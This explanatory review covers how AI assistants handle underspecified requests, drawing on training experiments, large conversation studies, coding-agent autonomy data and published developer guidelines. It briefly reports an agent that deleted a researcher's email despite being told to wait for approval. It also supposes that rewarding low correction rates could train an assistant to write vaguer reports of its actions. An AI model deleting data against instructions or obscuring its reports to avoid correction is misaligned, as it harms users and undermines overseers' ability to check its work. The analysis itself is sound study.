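Rewarding the model only for right answers barely taught it to ask questions, even though asking would have led to more right answers. A model that never asks can't learn that asking helps, and the timing reward gets it to start asking.

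Only about 16% of the queries in this dataset are ambiguous, so the 26% in the last row means that roughly three in five of the model's clarifying questions would be unnecessary. Out of 1,000 users, it would question about 140 of the 160 whose query was ambiguous and about 218 of the 840 whose query was clear. On NQ Open, a set of questions taken from Google queries, the model may instead have missed many ambiguities. It asked for clarification on 9.4% of the questions, which Li and colleagues present as suitably cautious. But NQ Open comes from Natural Questions, where Min and colleagues found ambiguities in more than half of the questions they tested.

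The timing reward also needs someone to label each training query as clear or ambiguous. People who write briefly or use regional expressions may disagree with the labels, and a model trained on those labels would then ask these users for clarification too often or too rarely.

*CLEAT* (2026) reports a similar balance for another trained agent. The agent asked about 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly judged whether to ask in 84% of all cases, vague and complete combined. Other methods with similar rates of asking differed considerably in how often they were right, so a high rate of asking about vague instructions is hard to interpret without the rate for complete ones.

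Training can also make a model less overconfident without making its questions much better. Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on their shopping task, and its success with vague users rose from 15% to 20% with imitation and 24% with reinforcement learning. The share of conversations that ended with the model confident in the wrong product fell much more, from 53% to 31% and 19%. Most of that drop came from conversations in which the trained model was still wrong but no longer confident. On the five products that people had tried, the trained versions succeeded 22.5% and 27.5% of the time, about the same as the untrained model's 26.6%. The drop in overconfidence is still useful, because an assistant that rates its own guess as poor has a reason to ask again, or at least to avoid irreversible actions.

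### Users who already know the answer

A simulated user given the complete instruction never forgets a detail or misunderstands a question. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their training assumes a cooperative user who answers accurately. Yet when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, even a few wrong answers can cancel the benefit of asking. Training on perfect answers also doesn't reward a model for checking surprising ones.

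Simulated users also stop answering for different reasons than real users do. In Pranav M R and colleagues' simulation, users lost patience at random, regardless of how good the questions were. Real participants answered fewer questions from the better assistant, probably because they felt they had already told it enough. The researchers suggest that a simulation could reproduce this by making the user's patience depend on how much important information is still missing.

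Dai and colleagues checked their simulated user by replacing it with people for three of the models. Success rates (41% with people and 42% with the simulation) and conversation lengths were almost the same. But the participants were describing tasks they had already completed, so their goals were as definite as the simulated user's. Dai and colleagues also report that scores changed considerably when they varied how the simulated user's intention develops.

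The same problem affects the test's vaguest requests. A parent who says "I need something to keep him busy" may have no toy in mind and might be happy with half the products on the page. The simulated parent starts with the same words but always has one particular excavator as its target, and the test counts every other toy as a mistake. An assistant that showed a real parent three good toys and helped them choose would have done its job, but it would fail this test unless the parent chose the excavator.

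Similarly, rewarding an assistant for recovering hidden details in a photograph means counting every detail as something the user wants. Someone who asks for a picture of a street may not care whether the car is red, but an assistant trained this way learns to ask anyway. *LHAW* comes closest to representing a user who is indifferent to some details, because its simulated user tells the agent to use its own judgement on anything except the details that the researchers removed. The agent still succeeds only if its result passes the original task's tests.

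These experiments therefore measure how readily and how well a model asks questions when a definite answer exists. They cannot show how a model treats a user who has not yet decided what they want, because every score depends on an answer the researchers chose in advance. To study such users, researchers would need to recruit people who are still undecided, randomly vary the assistant's first question, and check later whether participants still want what they chose.

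## How missing information shows up in real use

Unlike the experiments on clarifying questions, records of real conversations include users who haven't decided what they want, but the records have no correct answers written in advance.

### Friction in 249,834 conversations

Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed 249,834 conversations from April and May 2026 on the website of Anthropic's assistant Claude. To protect users' privacy, the Stanford researchers never saw the conversations. They wrote questions about them, a language model answered the questions for each conversation, and Anthropic gave the researchers totals for groups of similar conversations.

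One question was whether a conversation contained a moment of "friction", which includes misunderstandings, wrong outputs, unmet expectations, rounds of clarification and failed attempts to reach the user's goal. The model found friction in 49.7% of conversations and then described its main cause:

| Cause | Share of conversations with friction | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request was underspecified | 18.8% | 9% |
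| The request was underspecified and the assistant misinterpreted it | 42.0% | 21% |
| The task was beyond the assistant's abilities | 28.5% | 14% |
| The assistant made something up | 8.3% | 4% |
| Other | 2.4% | 1% |

On these figures, missing information contributed to trouble in about 30% of all conversations. That may be too high, because the labelling instructions listed an underspecified prompt as their first example of a cause, and it is easy to blame a disappointing answer on the request when a longer request might have prevented it. The friction rate is also a poor measure of how well an assistant handles unclear requests. Asking "Archive or delete?" may raise the rate, because a round of clarification counts as friction, while a wrong guess that the user doesn't notice may not.

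The researchers checked each labelling question on ten conversations from a public dataset. The model's labels matched theirs only 56% of the time at first, so they revised the instructions until every label matched. The final match is weak evidence of accuracy because they tested the final instructions on the same conversations they had used to improve them. Even on ten new conversations, a model that is right 75% of the time would get a perfect score about once in 18 tries.

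Users' requests were usually vague. On a six-point scale of precision, the most common score was 2, which means the request gave a general direction but lacked precision. Requests for the most serious tasks were about 21% more precise than requests for the least serious ones, and the conversations were longer, averaging 12.4 turns compared with 6.5. People therefore seem to put more effort into explaining what they want when a mistake would matter more.

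When friction occurred, about half of the users corrected the assistant directly or supplied what was missing, and 22.3% reworded their request. Direct repairs led to a productive outcome 61.8% of the time, and clarifying questions from the user 67.1%. Challenging the assistant's reasoning worked best, at 81.5%. Rewording worked less well, which makes sense if information is missing. Changing "clear out my old project files" to "tidy up my old project files" still doesn't tell the assistant whether to archive them, while "I meant archive" does.

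These figures don't show that a user would do better by switching strategies. Someone who can challenge the assistant's reasoning probably already knows a lot about the subject. The labelling instructions also defined productive friction partly as friction that leads to clarification, which favours users who ask clarifying questions.

### Who asks for clarification

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, counted clarifying questions and corrections in three sets of conversations. Two sets, WildChat and Bing Chat, contain real conversations with OpenAI's models. In the third, MultiWOZ, a person plays the assistant. A language model labelled each turn:

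| Share of turns | Model as assistant | Person as assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant clarifies | 2% | 2% |
| User clarifies | 6% | 3% |
| User corrects a misunderstanding | 18% | 3% |
| User rewords a request | 5% | 4% |
| Assistant gives much more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |

The paper reports that language models were a third as likely as people to clarify. But in that comparison the models were acting as assistants and the people as users. People who played assistants clarified as rarely as the models did.

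The difference between human assistants and models is clearer for follow-up questions, which build on something already understood. "Do you mean archive or delete?" is a clarifying question, and "Which drive should I put them on?" is a follow-up. Users asked 15.6 times as many follow-ups as the models, but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants. The two kinds are hard to tell apart, and the researchers' early disagreements were largely about this distinction. Since both can elicit missing information, counting only clarifying questions probably understates how much more the human assistants asked than the models did.

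Users also corrected models six times as often as they corrected human assistants. This may be partly because the models ask too little, but Shaikh and colleagues warn that the tasks differ enough to make direct comparisons difficult. In WildChat, 12% of users' first messages showed signs of an earlier misunderstanding, such as a correction or a reworded request. After such a message, the next one had a 30% chance of showing them too. One misunderstanding may lead to another, or some requests may be harder to explain throughout.

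RIFTS is a test built from 1,740 opening messages in WildChat. One message, "I need to remove a heart", could be about a photograph, a game or surgery. The tested models, all from 2024 or early 2025, asked no question on 96% of the messages that needed none, but asked the appropriate kind of question on only about 2% of the rest.

Newer models seem to handle missing information better. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, took 2,000 WildChat conversations in which the user had written only one message, and had newer models answer the same messages. Language models labelled 39.5% of the original answers as going ahead without needed clarification, compared with 21.7% of those from Claude Sonnet 4.6. Silent assumptions fell from 15.8% to 10.0%, but answers that contained more than the user wanted rose from 17.2% to 27.9%. A long answer can cover several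 meanings of a question, so the newer model may have improved partly by doing that instead of asking which one the user meant. This doesn't work when an agent has to either keep or delete a file.

### When a coding agent stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. The software company Cosmic reports that on the most complex tasks, the agent asked in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%.

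Complex tasks involve more decisions, so the agent may ask more questions on them without being less sure what the user wants. This makes the pattern less reassuring. If a task involves ten times as many decisions and the agent asks twice as many questions, it asks about a smaller share of them. Anthropic cautions that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect how often it stops.

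Unclear requests account for only part of the stopping. Claude, which also did the labelling, gave these as the commonest reasons:

| Why the agent stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To collect diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

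Some of the choices between approaches probably concern preferences the user hadn't stated, so 13% is probably too low a figure for missing information about what the user wants. The most common reason users interrupted was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In these cases, the user noticed a gap that the agent either hadn't noticed or hadn't asked about.

Users change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. New users let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They therefore rely more on spotting a misreading while the agent is working, which is fine for most code but may be too late to prevent a permanent deletion. Such actions seem rare. In a separate sample of actions by agents built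 by Anthropic's customers, 0.8% appeared irreversible.

### What developers tell their models to do

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents on how their models should treat unclear requests. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith say Claude should look for the most plausible interpretation of what its principals want and read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several words, while someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed. Claude should ask for clarification when there is "genuine ambiguity", but the constitution lists asking unnecessary questions on simple agentic tasks among the habits that make Claude annoying and less useful.

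OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that agents should fill in missing details themselves while controlling the side effects of their actions. They should favour reversible actions and avoid unpleasant surprises, but weigh this against finishing quickly. The February 2025 version includes the guideline "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" (quoted by thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*). Guidelines are the easiest rules to override, and a developer or user can do so implicitly. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that is told "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. To prevent this, the assistant should identify which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and ask as appropriate.

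Suppose a user says "clear out my old project files", and 70% of the people who say this want the files archived. Under the constitution, archiving is the most plausible interpretation, though a 70/30 split might also count as genuine ambiguity. Under the Model Spec, archiving is attractive because the user can undo it, and the assistant should say that it took "clear out" to mean "archive". Both documents allow the assistant to archive the files and report what it did.

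If 80% of users wanted deletion instead, the documents' different starting points would matter more. An assistant that relied only on the most plausible interpretation would delete the files, whereas one that started from the Model Spec's advice on side effects would ask first or move them somewhere recoverable. The constitution also tells Claude to avoid severe or irreversible harm, but Claude would have to judge whether losing these files was serious enough to count.

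Neither approach supplies the numbers that a value-of-information calculation needs, such as how much worse a wrong deletion is than a wrong archive, so the model has to estimate them. The documents also describe the behavior the companies are aiming for, and both companies say their models don't always behave that way.

An agent can act against its user's wishes even when the instructions are clear. In February 2026, an agent deleted a researcher's email after the researcher had told it to wait for approval. The agent apparently lost that instruction before acting, so better clarifying questions would not have fixed the problem. A more direct remedy is software that blocks the action until the user approves it, even if the agent has lost the instruction. Claude Code works this way by default, although many experienced users turn the approvals off.

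### Misreadings that nobody reports

Someone reading a conversation afterwards usually infers what the user wanted from the user's next message. If the assistant archives files the user wanted deleted and the user replies "No, I wanted them gone", the reader can see the misreading. But if the user says nothing, the conversation looks the same as one in which archiving was right.

Potts and Sudhof tried to estimate how many failures users leave unmentioned. They had a language model label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, and it found failures in 63% of them. In 79% of these, the user gave no clear sign that anything was wrong. One of the most common types was the "silent mismatch", in which the assistant pursues a different goal from the user's, but the answer is plausible enough that the user doesn't object.

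The 79% figure partly reflects how short the conversations were. In 63% of the sample, the user wrote only one message and so could not have objected to the answer. Among longer conversations, the share of failures with no clear sign fell to 50%.

The labels also have a limit that better models can't remove, because a labelling model that sees only "clear out my old project files" has no more information about what the user meant than the assistant had. Two labelling models agreed well with each other, but that doesn't show that their labels matched what the user wanted. The models agreed most when both worked from the same short list of signals, such as whether the user had expressed frustration, and less when they read the conversations.

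Suppose an assistant misreads a share $m$ of requests, and users notice and report a share $d$ of those misreadings. Leaving aside mistaken complaints, the share of conversations that contain a correction is

$$c=m\,d.$$

If 10% of conversations contain a correction, the assistant may have misread 10% of requests and been corrected every time, or misread 30% and been corrected a third of the time. A million more conversations would give a more exact correction rate but would not separate the rate of misreading from the share of misreadings that users correct. In the terms used for reward functions, the records only partially identify the rate of misreading, which must be at least 10%.

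Even that minimum holds only if every correction responds to a real misreading. Among the users who interrupted Claude Code, 5% did so to change their requirements mid-task. Others may decide what they want only during the exchange, and then "correct" an assistant that had not misunderstood anything.

Users also report some types of mistakes more often than others. If an assistant archives files on the same disk when the user wanted to free up space, the user may notice within minutes. If it deletes files the user wanted archived, the user may discover the loss only a year later, and complain in a different conversation or not at all. Counting corrections can therefore underestimate how often the most harmful mistakes occur.

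Judging assistants by how often users correct them is risky, because users can only correct the misreadings they notice. An assistant that reports "I permanently deleted 340 files" will probably receive more corrections than one that reports "Your project files are all sorted", even if both misread the same number of requests. A developer who rewarded low correction rates could end up training the assistant to write vaguer reports.

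A developer could learn more by contacting a random sample of users a week later, showing them exactly what the assistant did, and asking whether that was what they had meant. This could reveal mistakes the users hadn't noticed, though the answers would still depend on users' memories and on their having meant something definite.
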